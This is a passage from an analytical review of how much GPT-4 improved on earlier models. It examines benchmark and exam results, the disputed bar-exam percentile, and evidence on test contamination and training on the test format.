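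Imagen uses T5, a Google language model trained only on text. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found that enlarging the language model improved the pictures much more than enlarging the part that draws them. Some of the progress in image generation therefore came from progress in language models. Rombach and colleagues mainly reduced the computation needed. They first trained a network to compress and restore images, then ran the diffusion on the compressed versions, which made the process at least 2.7 times as fast in one test. Stable Diffusion uses this method and could run on a good home computer.

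FID probably understates how much the pictures improved. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) had more than 1,000 people judge whether images were real or came from one of 41 generators. On three of the four image collections, people most often mistook diffusion models' images for real ones, yet GANs often had better FID scores. Stein and colleagues attributed much of this mismatch to Inception. In portraits, for instance, the features that most affect its output are typically not part of the face. They recommended replacing Inception with a newer network, DINOv2.

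That may not be enough. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, generated images with Stable Diffusion using 15 to 50 steps of noise removal. More steps generally gave better pictures, as judged by a model that predicts human preferences. FID improved along with the pictures on two collections of faces but got worse on COCO and ImageNet, the two collections behind the scores above. FID's response still depended on the collection when they replaced Inception with DINOv2. Their explanation is that on very varied collections FID mostly follows recall, so a generator that draws better but less varied pictures can score worse.

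Asking people to compare images directly avoids the problem. Saharia and colleagues showed raters an Imagen picture next to a real photograph with the same caption and asked which looked more real. The raters chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. For scenes without people, the figure was 43.9%.

### Speech

Speech recognition already looked nearly solved in 2018 on its best-known test, LibriSpeech, a set of clear recordings of people reading aloud. The best word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) fell from 5.3% in 2015 to 1.4% in 2021, compared with about 5.8% for people. But on other recordings, models trained on LibriSpeech made roughly twice as many errors as a person.

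OpenAI's Whisper closed most of that gap. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and the transcripts that came with it. They used a standard transformer so that any improvement would come from the training rather than a new design. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, both had an error rate of 2.7% on LibriSpeech. On 13 other sets of recordings, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%, without training on any of those sets. A chart of LibriSpeech records would not show this progress, because Whisper's score there was about as good as the best systems of mid-2019.

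Radford and colleagues also sent 25 recordings to professional transcription services. The human-only services beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and a computer-assisted service beat it by 1.15 percentage points. Whisper's accuracy varied widely across languages, and its error rate roughly halved for every sixteenfold increase in training audio in a language.

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) takes Whisper as a sign that large and varied data can substitute for careful selection. That needs some qualification for English, where increasing a medium-sized model's training data from about 54,000 hours to the full 680,000 reduced the error rate only from 10.9% to 9.9%. Radford and colleagues also worked hard to remove bad transcripts, including those that other speech recognition programs had produced.

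### Programming contests

Programming contest problems are much harder than those in HumanEval. In one medium-difficulty problem, the program receives two strings of letters and must decide whether someone typing the first could end up with the second by pressing Backspace in place of some of the letters. It must do this quickly for strings of up to 100,000 letters and pass tests that the contestants can't see.

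*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's attempt at such problems. DeepMind trained a transformer on 715 gigabytes of public code and then fine-tuned it on past contest problems. For each new problem, AlphaCode writes up to a million programs and discards the roughly 99% that fail the examples in the problem statement. It runs the rest on extra inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. It then submits one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all. The grouping works for the same reason as the voting that raised Minerva's mathematics scores.

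On ten programming contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode finished behind 54.3% of participants on average, slightly below the median. It finished behind 21% in its best contest and 74% in its worst. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1238, higher than 72% of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. They suspect the rating looks better than the placings because stronger programmers compete more often.

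Earlier language models had solved about 1% to 5% of the problems in similar collections. AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the problems in one of Li and colleagues' own sets when it generated a million programs per problem, and 21.0% when it generated a thousand. The earlier scores come from different problems, but they are if anything too high, because 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the older tests were wrong.

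### Games, and the fields that moved slowly

Games don't have a comparable scale, because beating a champion shows that a system has passed a certain level but not how much it has improved. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at a restricted version of the team game Dota 2. DeepMind's MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without being given the rules. In 2022, Meta's CICERO played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, against people online, using a language model to talk and a separate planning program to choose its moves. MIT Technology Review's *DeepMind's protein-folding AI has solved a 50-year-old grand challenge of biology* (2020) called DeepMind's skill "superhuman" in games from Go to StarCraft. That is generous for StarCraft, where leading professionals still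 won games against AlphaStar.

AlphaStar, OpenAI Five and MuZero learned largely by playing enormous numbers of games, which is possible because a computer can simulate a game quickly and always determine who won. Progress was slower in fields where experience was harder to gather. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021, and its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba cited a lack of data as one reason. Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers near Phoenix in 2020, but at the end of 2022 driverless taxis still covered only parts of a few cities.

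### Many specialised systems or one general one?

GPT-4 changed little in most of these fields. It accepts images as well as text but produces only text, and its release did not improve protein prediction, image generation, speech recognition or game playing. Even in programming contests, OpenAI reported a rating of only 392 for GPT-4, lower than AlphaCode's, though AlphaCode had made far more attempts per problem.

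Neural networks therefore made large advances in far more fields during the five years than with GPT-4. In July 2022 DeepMind released predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins, when determining just one in a laboratory could take years, and GPT-4 offered nothing comparable. Counting fields is partly unfair, because it compares five years of work by a whole research community with a single model from one company. The count also depends on how finely one divides the fields. And the advances were not entirely independent, since AlphaFold 2, Whisper, AlphaCode and the part of Imagen that processes captions all build on the transformer or the attention mechanism at its core.

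The case for GPT-4 is that a specialised system helps only with its own task. To build AlphaCode, DeepMind had to collect contest problems, design a way of choosing between programs and fine-tune a model, and the resulting system could not do other tasks, such as summarising a letter. An improvement to a general model helps with law questions, translation and code at the same time, as well as requests that nobody prepared it for. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program-writing systems, reports that AlphaCode's successor drew on Gemini, Google's general model, which lends this view some support.

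But GPT-3 could already take on a new task from a prompt in 2020, and ChatGPT had made that easy for everyone by the end of 2022. General models therefore count among the gains of 2018 to 2022, along with AlphaFold and the image generators. GPT-4 added image input and did a wide range of tasks better than earlier general models, so the case for GPT-4 based on breadth depends on how large that improvement was.

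## What could GPT-4 do that earlier models could not?

Earlier systems could already do most of the language tasks that GPT-4 could do in March 2023, but GPT-4 did them with a single model and usually made fewer mistakes than its best rivals. Most of the evidence comes from two tables in OpenAI's technical report, one of benchmark scores and one of results on exams written for people. OpenAI and its partners chose and ran those tests themselves, so independent checks are stronger evidence where they exist.

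### Benchmarks

OpenAI tested the pre-RLHF base model on seven benchmarks, with solved examples in the prompt for all except HumanEval. The table compares the results with those of GPT-3.5 and the best outside systems.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best outside language model, few-shot | Best outside system, tuning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 86.4 | 70.0 | 70.7 (U-PaLM) | 75.2 (Flan-PaLM) |
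| HellaSwag | common sense about everyday events | 95.3 | 85.5 | 84.2 (LLaMA) | 85.6 (ALUM) |
| ARC | grade-school science | 96.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 (PaLM) | 86.5 (ST-MoE) |
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 87.5 | 81.6 | 85.1 (PaLM) | 85.1 (PaLM) |
| HumanEval | short Python programs | 67.0 | 48.1 | 26.2 (PaLM) | 65.8 (GPT-3.5 with CodeT) |
| DROP | reading combined with arithmetic | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 (PaLM) | 88.4 (QDGAT) |
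| GSM8K | grade-school word problems | 92.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 (Minerva) | 87.3 (tuned Chinchilla) |

Across seven benchmarks, GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5 by an average of about 16 points and the best few-shot rival by 18. The two leads are similar because GPT-3.5 and the few-shot rivals score within two points of each other on four of the benchmarks. When tuned systems are included, GPT-4's average lead over the best system falls by almost three quarters, to 4.5 points.

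The size of GPT-4's gain on HumanEval depends heavily on the baseline. Its score of 67.0% is 40.8 points above PaLM, 18.9 above GPT-3.5 and 1.2 above the previous record, a margin of about two problems out of 164. GPT-3.5 set that record with CodeT, a method in which the model writes many programs and its own tests for each problem, and the test results determine which program is chosen. An older model had therefore almost reached GPT-4's score in 2022 by using more computation per problem. The 18.9-point gain is still the fairer measure of the model itself, since GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both answered without such help. CodeT would also work with GPT-4, and would presumably raise its score above 67%.

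The lead on MMLU is much less sensitive to the baseline. GPT-4 scored 16.4 points above GPT-3.5 and 11.2 above Flan-PaLM, the previous record holder. It got 13.6% of the questions wrong, compared with Flan-PaLM's 24.8%, and came within about three and a half points of the score that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated for experts. OpenAI also used a translation program to put MMLU into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier language models had scored in English. Those 24 included Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which have far less text to learn from. Some translations lost subtle information, which may have lowered GPT-4's scores, and some kept proper nouns in English, which may have raised them.

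DROP is the only one of these seven benchmarks on which a specialised system still beat GPT-4. QDGAT, a network designed in 2020 for reasoning about numbers in a text, scored 7.5 points higher. When GPT-3 came out, specialised systems were usually ahead of it.

GPT-4's largest gain over GPT-3.5, 34.9 points on GSM8K, is also the least certain. OpenAI lists chain-of-thought prompting for GPT-4's score but not for GPT-3.5's, so some of the gap may come from the prompts. OpenAI also included some of GSM8K's training problems in GPT-4's pretraining data, and advises treating the result as between few-shot prompting and full tuning. Minerva's 58.8% is for a single answer per problem. With voting among several answers, Minerva had already reached 78.5%, which puts GPT-4 13.5 points ahead instead of 33.

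The table doesn't include MATH, the competition benchmark on which Minerva made its biggest advance. OpenAI's report gives no MATH score for GPT-4, and OpenAI had mixed some of that benchmark's training problems into pretraining too. The report therefore doesn't allow a like-for-like comparison on harder mathematics, and GSM8K is a poor substitute because its problems need only simple arithmetic.

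### Exams

OpenAI tested the models on recent official exam papers or on practice exams it had bought. For multiple-choice questions, it gave the model solved examples with explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing a letter. In most subjects, OpenAI refined its prompts on one paper, then ran the model once on a second paper to get the score. For each essay question, it collected a single answer, and one or two paid graders with experience of such essays marked the answer. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 went through nearly the same procedure, so comparisons between them are more reliable than comparisons of either with people.

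| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile among people) | GPT-4 (percentile among people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 (about 10th) | 298 (about 90th) |
| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal, out of 150 | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| AP Calculus BC, graded 1 to 5 | 1 (0–7th) | 4 (43rd–59th) |
| AP Chemistry, graded 1 to 5 | 2 (22nd–46th) | 4 (71st–88th) |
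| GRE Writing, out of 6 | 4 (about 54th) | 4 (about 54th) |
| AP English Language, graded 1 to 5 | 2 (14th–44th) | 2 (14th–44th) |
| AP English Literature, graded 1 to 5 | 2 (8th–22nd) | 2 (8th–22nd) |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 36 (10th–19th) | 30 (6th–12th) |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest, out of 150 | 30 (4th–8th) | 60 (45th–66th) |
| Codeforces programming rating | 260 (below 5th) | 392 (below 5th) |

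(AP exams are taken by American high school students for university credit, and the GRE is for admission to graduate school.)

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on 26 of the 34 tests in OpenAI's full table, equally well on seven and worse on one. On three of the seven ties, GPT-3.5 already had the top grade. The gains were large in calculus, chemistry and biology, where questions have definite answers that often take several steps to reach. GPT-4 did no better on exams that mainly test writing or literary analysis. The grading may be too coarse to show a small improvement there, since GRE Writing consists of just two essays and the AP scale has five grades.

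GPT-4 answered five of the 25 questions on AMC 10 correctly, one fewer than GPT-3.5. Each question has five options, so guessing would also get five right on average. On AMC 12, which is meant for older students, GPT-4 got ten right. With so few questions, these results could easily change on a different set of questions, which makes the drop on AMC 10 less surprising.

The Codeforces ratings also call for caution. OpenAI gave each model ten attempts per problem in ten recent contests, then simulated each contest a hundred times to find the rating at which the model would settle. The model solved nothing in about half of the simulations and got a rating of zero, which lowers the average. GPT-4's best rating on a single contest was about 1300, and GPT-3.5's was about 1000. Results on LeetCode, a site of practice problems for programmers, show the improvement more directly. GPT-4 solved 31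 of 41 easy problems, while GPT-3.5 solved 12. GPT-4 also solved 21 of 80 medium problems to GPT-3.5's 8, and 3 of 45 hard problems to GPT-3.5's 0.

An independent test found a smaller improvement. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, gave ChatGPT a second-year university exam on algorithms that they had written before they thought of the experiment. They copied its answers onto an exam paper by hand and mixed it in with those of about 200 students, without telling the teaching assistants who graded them. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, scored 20.5 out of 40, just above the pass mark of 20. When GPT-4 came out, they repeated the test, this time with graders who knew whose paper it was, and it scored 24, level with the average student.

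On an exam that Bordt and von Luxburg gave to both models, GPT-4 answered some harder multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 had missed, and found the shortest routes through a network described only in code. They estimated that its 17% relative improvement over GPT-3.5 was roughly in the middle of the gains on OpenAI's list of exams. Unlike OpenAI, they gave the models no worked examples. The exam also postdates GPT-4's pretraining, so its questions can't have been in the pretraining data, although similar exercises with solutions are easy to find online. This result doesn't show how much leaked questions could have raised the scores on OpenAI's exams.

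### The bar exam

OpenAI's best-known claim was that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. The test was the Uniform Bar Exam, which American states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer tasks based on documents supplied with the exam. Katz, Bommarito and Gao ran the test on GPT-4 with the legal software company Casetext. OpenAI reported a total score of 298, with 158 for multiple choice and 140 for the written half.

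The percentile is harder to trace. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for it in OpenAI's report, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. In a footnote to an early draft, Katz and colleagues wrote that GPT-4's score approached the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent exam. The best-known such charts came from Illinois, which had a similar exam of its own until 2019. On the chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile.

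But most law graduates take the bar exam in July, and those who fail can try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters score much lower, so the same score falls at a higher percentile in February than in July. On the July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

July also includes some repeaters, so Martínez estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates only. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The official average for first-timers on the multiple-choice half is 143.8, and the written half is scaled to match, which gives 287.6 for the whole exam. He worked out the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

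$$\sigma = \frac{x - \mu}{z}$$

Here *x* is the pass mark, *μ* is the average score, and *z* is the number of standard deviations between them, calculated from the share of candidates who failed. On the resulting curve, GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 62nd percentile.

His last comparison was with people who passed. The most common pass mark, 270, is at the 31st percentile of first-timers. Leaving out everyone below that mark, the share of the remaining candidates whom GPT-4 beat is

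$$\frac{62 - 31}{100 - 31} \approx 45\%$$

Martínez's abstract puts this at the 48th percentile, but his results tables agree with the 45th.

| Compared with | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 2nd | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
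| Candidates who passed | 0 | 45th | 69th | 15th |

First-time candidates are probably the best comparison group for judging GPT-4's performance on the exam. Comparing it with people who passed is more relevant to whether it matches qualified lawyers, but that standard is harsh because anyone who barely passes ranks at the bottom of the group. Against first-time candidates, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is 60 percentile points. This is smaller than the 80 points that OpenAI's figures imply but still very large, and Martínez himself called it impressive.

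Martínez also questioned the written score. Official graders use a detailed rubric for each question, undergo training, and practise on sample answers until they agree. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland, whose scores are unknown. The graders were lawyers from the research team, and they knew at first that they were grading a model. Independent lawyers later graded some of the answers without knowing this and gave equal or higher scores, but they apparently had no official rubric or training either. GPT-4 also did no better than GPT-3.5 on other essay exams, which is another reason for doubt. Martínez estimates that a written score nine points lower would put GPT-4 at the 24th percentile of first-timers on that half of the exam.

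The multiple-choice score is more reliable. Martínez repeated that part 50 times with slightly varied settings, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original 75.7%. However, the prompt made a considerable difference. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when the prompt included several solved examples. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles.

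VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile. Neither side disputes that GPT-4 passed. Its score was 28 points above the most common pass mark and, according to Katz and colleagues, above the mark in every jurisdiction that uses the exam. Only a large error in the written score would change that. GPT-3.5 had failed by a wide margin, so passing the bar exam is one of the clearest examples of something GPT-4 could do that its predecessor could not. The claim that GPT-4 beat nine out of ten candidates holds only for a group made up largely of people who had already failed the exam.

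### Exams and the work they stand for

Even if the percentile is accurate, it is unclear what an exam score shows about a model. Martínez points out that the bar exam tests general principles, not the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions. A model trained on a large amount of legal text is also in effect taking an open-book exam, while people take it from memory. GPT-4 did worst on the written half, which is closest to a lawyer's work.

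Exams work for people because abilities tend to go together. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also read a long contract, notice what is missing and remember what a client said last week, so the exam doesn't need to test those things. Nobody had shown that the same holds for language models, and OpenAI's own results suggest that it doesn't. GPT-4 scored in the top 1% on a biology olympiad but did no better than guessing on AMC 10, a combination that would be rare in a student. Bordt and von Luxburg, who tested ChatGPT on a computer science exam, similarly warned against concluding that it understands the subject the way a passing student does.

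The defenders of the bar exam result had a more practical use in mind. In Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Katz described such technology as a possible "force multiplier" that could bring legal services to more people. This is a reasonable reply, because a tool can help a lawyer, or someone who can't afford one, without doing the whole job. But passing an exam is only indirect evidence that the tool would help. The press release also claims that GPT-4 can perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better, which the exam doesn't establish.

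The objection is weaker when exam scores are used to compare two models. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 take the same exam in the same way and GPT-4 scores 85 points higher, it has improved at something, even if neither model could practise law. It is unclear how much of that improvement carries over to ordinary work.

### Everyday requests

OpenAI's preference test comes closer to ordinary use. The company collected 5,214 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT or its developer service, and had both models answer each one. Paid labellers judged which answer the user would have wanted, without knowing which model had written it. They preferred GPT-4's answer for 70.2% of the requests.

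If the two models were equally good, the figure would be about 50%. GPT-4 was clearly better, but the labellers did not prefer its answer for roughly three requests in ten, a less dramatic difference than on the bar exam. Many everyday requests were probably easy enough for GPT-3.5 to handle well. OpenAI had also removed very short and very common messages, such as greetings. The models would presumably have differed little on those, so the figure for all messages may have been lower. The labellers were not the users themselves and could have missed factual errors in well-written answers.

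### Image input

GPT-3.5 accepts only text, while GPT-4 can also take images. In OpenAI's examples, GPT-4 explained what is unusual about a photograph of a man ironing on the back of a taxi, and explained the joke in a map of the world made of chicken nuggets. It also added two figures from a chart of meat consumption, solved a physics problem from a photographed page in French, and summarised a research paper from pictures of its pages. OpenAI selected these successes, and its report has no vision benchmark scores to show how often GPT-4 fails.

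The exams provide little evidence about GPT-4's ability to interpret images. It got the same score with and without images on 25 of the 34 tests, many of which contain no images. With images, it gained six points on the mathematical part of the GRE, rising from about the 62nd percentile to the 80th, and 12 points on AMC 12, but did slightly worse on AMC 10 and a chemistry olympiad. On questions that required written answers, OpenAI described any diagrams in words instead of showing them to the model.

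GPT-4 was the first model in OpenAI's GPT series to accept images as input, though DeepMind's Flamingo could already answer questions about pictures in 2022 after seeing a few examples. GPT-4 combined image input with much stronger general abilities, but most people couldn't try this feature until OpenAI began offering it to ChatGPT users in September 2023, six months after the model's launch.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

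Researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, tested GPT-4 before its launch. In March 2023 they published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of a system with general intelligence. In one test, they asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall over (WinBuzzer, 2023). They found its solution ingenious and wondered whether they were seeing a new form of intelligence.

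An invented puzzle like this has an advantage over an exam because its answer is unlikely to be on the internet already. It can also reveal abilities that no benchmark covers. But one good answer doesn't show how often the model would succeed with other objects or different wording, and without a scoring rule, the assessment depends heavily on who is judging. The Microsoft researchers acknowledged that their approach was subjective and informal. PYMNTS's *Microsoft's 'General Artificial Intelligence' Claims Spark Debate* quotes Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who saw that admission as a sign that companies were using the research paper format for publicity.

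Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of large language models, objected that outsiders could not test the paper's main claim because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's design or training data. Without the data, an outsider can't tell whether the model has solved a new problem or adapted a solution to a similar one. Marcus added that OpenAI had started to train on what users typed, so even a newly invented puzzle might soon be in the training data. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue more generally that recent developments in AI have made it easy to see signs of general intelligence that are not there.

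These criticisms weaken the claim about general intelligence more than the claim that GPT-4 was better than its predecessors, which the scored tests support. Marcus thought GPT-4 had the same kinds of strengths and weaknesses as earlier models. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that GPT-4 had similar limitations to earlier GPT models and still invented facts and made reasoning errors. But GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest version of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's own tests of factual accuracy, whose questions OpenAI had designed to trip models up.

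## How much of the measured gain came from having seen the tests?

Benchmarks and exam papers end up on the web along with their answers, so a model trained on a large part of the web may score well for reasons other than ability. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Another is training on the test task, in which a model trains on the same format and kind of question without necessarily seeing the test's own questions. This is like a student working through past papers, which few people would call cheating. But if GPT-4 had done far more of this training than GPT-3.5, part of the gap between their scores would reflect preparation rather than ability.

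### OpenAI's search for leaked questions

OpenAI looked for test questions in GPT-4's pretraining data by matching text. It first reduced both to letters and digits. From each question it took three random stretches of 50 characters (about ten words each), or the whole question if that was shorter, and searched the training data for them. A single match was enough to flag the question. OpenAI then recalculated each exam score using only the unflagged questions and reported the lower of the original and recalculated scores.

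The search can miss leaked questions and flag ones that never leaked. It misses a question reposted with new names and numbers every few words, because no 50-character stretch stays the same, and it also misses paraphrases and translations. It checks the question and any accompanying passage but not the answer, so a literature exam that quotes a famous poem will produce a match even if the exam never leaked. OpenAI acknowledges both kinds of error. It also didn't search the RLHF data, which it considered too small to contain many test questions.

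| Test | Questions flagged | GPT-4, all questions | GPT-4, unflagged questions only | GPT-3.5, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE Writing, out of 6 | 100% | 4 | no score possible | 4 |
| AP English Literature, 1 to 5 | 92% | 2 | no score possible | 2 |
| AP English Language, 1 to 5 | 79% | 2 | no score possible | 2 |
| AP US History, 1 to 5 | 73% | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| AP World History, 1 to 5 | 47% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
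| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 | 149 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 | 147 |
| HumanEval | 25% | 67.0% | 65.6% | 48.1% |
| MMLU | about 0.6% | 86.4% | not given | 70.0% |
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 0% | 298 | 298 | 213 |

Removing the flagged questions changed GPT-4's scores little. Without them, GPT-4 with image input scored lower on only one exam in OpenAI's full list, SAT Math (700 instead of 710 out of 800), and higher on four.

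The LSAT result is the oddest, because GPT-4 did worse on the questions it had supposedly seen. It answered 25 of the 39 flagged questions correctly (64%) and 51 of the other 61 (84%). The 169 in the table is its score on the unflagged questions, scaled up to a whole exam. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4*, a newsletter article, objects that nobody has ever taken an LSAT with 39% of its questions missing, and that the missing ones may have been the hardest. This is a fair objection to the 169, though OpenAI's headline score is the lower 163. If the flagged questions were harder, GPT-4 might have done even worse on them without some help from memory, so rescoring can't rule that help out.

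A comparison across exams is more informative about the step from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on four of the five exams that overlapped most with its training data, while one of its largest gains was on the bar exam, which had no overlap. If leaked questions had produced the gains, the exams with more overlap should have shown larger gains. I wouldn't give this too much weight, because the exams with the most overlap depend a good deal on essays, and having seen an essay question doesn't give the model an answer to it.

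On most of the benchmarks the overlap is too small to matter, provided the search found most of it. Even if GPT-4 answered every flagged MMLU question from memory and would otherwise have missed them all, its 16.4-point lead over GPT-3.5 would shrink by only 0.6 points. The overlap matters more on HumanEval. Without the flagged problems, GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 falls from 18.9 points to 17.5, and it loses its narrow lead over the previous record of 65.8%, although that record still includes those problems.

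OpenAI also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, had accidentally entered the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. It deliberately included GSM8K's training problems, which made up a tiny fraction of the data. The search flagged only about 1% of the benchmark's separate test problems, so GPT-4 was trained on this kind of problem but had apparently seen few of those on the test.

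All these figures describe GPT-4's training data. OpenAI published no overlap figures for GPT-3.5, so the available figures can't show which model gained more from leaked questions.

### Problems from after the training cutoff

Most of GPT-4's pretraining data dates from before September 2021, which allows a check that doesn't depend on OpenAI's search. The contest site Codeforces dates its problems and rates their difficulty. A model that relies on skill should do about as well on problems from just after the cutoff as on equally hard ones from just before it.

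Soon after GPT-4's release, Horace He, a machine learning engineer, tested it on some of the easiest problems on the programming contest site Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, found that it regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. They concluded that OpenAI may have tested GPT-4 on its own training data. These were small, informal tests, but *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) reports the same sharp fall after September 2021 at every level of difficulty.

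Memorisation is the obvious explanation for such a sudden drop, but it is less clear which published scores it inflated. OpenAI based GPT-4's low Codeforces rating of 392 on ten recent contests, so memorisation probably contributed little to it. Memorisation is a greater concern for coding tests with older problems, where OpenAI's text search might have missed reworded copies. For example, OpenAI flagged none of the LeetCode problems it used, but the search would also have flagged none if the training data contained the same problems in different words.

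GPT-4 did better on recent LeetCode problems than on Codeforces. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a Microsoft paper, tested it on 100 LeetCode problems posted after 8 October 2022 and found that it performed at about the level of human users. But LeetCode specialises in job interview questions, which can circulate for some time before the site posts them. A recent posting date is therefore weaker evidence than on Codeforces that a problem was absent from GPT-4's training data.

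Horace He tested only GPT-4, as did Narayanan and Kapoor. Their results show that GPT-4's success on old contest problems overstates its ability to solve new ones. They don't show whether GPT-3.5's scores were less inflated, and we would need to know that before subtracting anything from the gap between the two models.

### Freshly written problems

A more direct test is to write new questions that match an old benchmark. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K at the data company Scale AI. They showed paid writers three GSM8K problems that took a certain number of steps and asked for a new one that took the same number. The writers weren't allowed to use language models. In one of the new problems, Lee has bought six shares at $40 each and wants to know what price would earn him $24. (The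 answer is $44.)

Other workers then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out those where the answers differed. It also dropped some problems so that the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's. Of the 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained and became the new benchmark, GSM1k.

The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, which the team checked in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be very slightly easier. GPT-2, which OpenAI released before GSM8K existed, did equally badly on both sets.

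| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% |

The largest drop on the new problems was eight points, and several families of smaller models, including Microsoft's Phi and many from the French company Mistral, consistently did worse on them than on the old ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 barely changed. GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by 15 points on the old problems and 17 on the new ones, so leaked questions can't account for its lead on this benchmark.

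The gap is also much smaller than the 34.9 points in OpenAI's comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same kind of prompt, with five worked solutions, and OpenAI apparently did not, which probably explains part of the difference. But they tested both models between April and July 2024, after OpenAI had released newer versions of each, so their scores can't replace OpenAI's figures for the March 2023 models.

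A model that scores equally well on GSM8K and the new problems may still have seen GSM8K's test problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models reason well enough that having seen them doesn't matter. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop on the new problems, and it seems unlikely that the company kept leaked questions out of that model's training data alone. Zhang and colleagues also found that models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text, a sign of having seen it, tended to drop more, but the correlation was loose. Some models that showed little sign of having memorised the test still did worse on the new problems. Their developers may have trained on similar material or used GSM8K scores to choose among versions of the model.

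The computer science exam at Tübingen was new too, and it's the only one of these tests that university students also took. GPT-4 scored 24 points, 3.5 more than ChatGPT had with GPT-3.5, but its answers weren't graded blind. Bordt and von Luxburg later noticed that a grader had missed a mistake in ChatGPT's answers, which should have received 20 points instead of 20.5.

The individual answers suggest that familiar material helped. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 earned full marks for dynamic programming, a technique for building a solution out of smaller ones, in a question that students found hard. It struggled to carry out standard algorithms step by step, which students found among the easiest parts of the exam. Textbooks and websites contain many finished dynamic programming solutions, but to trace an algorithm on a new example, the model has to work through each step. GPT-4 did better on one of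 these tracing questions, about finding shortest routes, which is at least some evidence of progress beyond recall.

### Practising the test's format

New questions don't remove the advantage of practice, because a model that has practised on thousands of school arithmetic problems will also do better on new problems of the same kind, such as those in GSM1k. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) therefore gave every model the practice instead.

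They collected 56 pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. From around that time, developers' reports increasingly mentioned training on instructions and question-and-answer text during pretraining, or choosing the training data according to benchmark results. For each benchmark, the team fitted the equation

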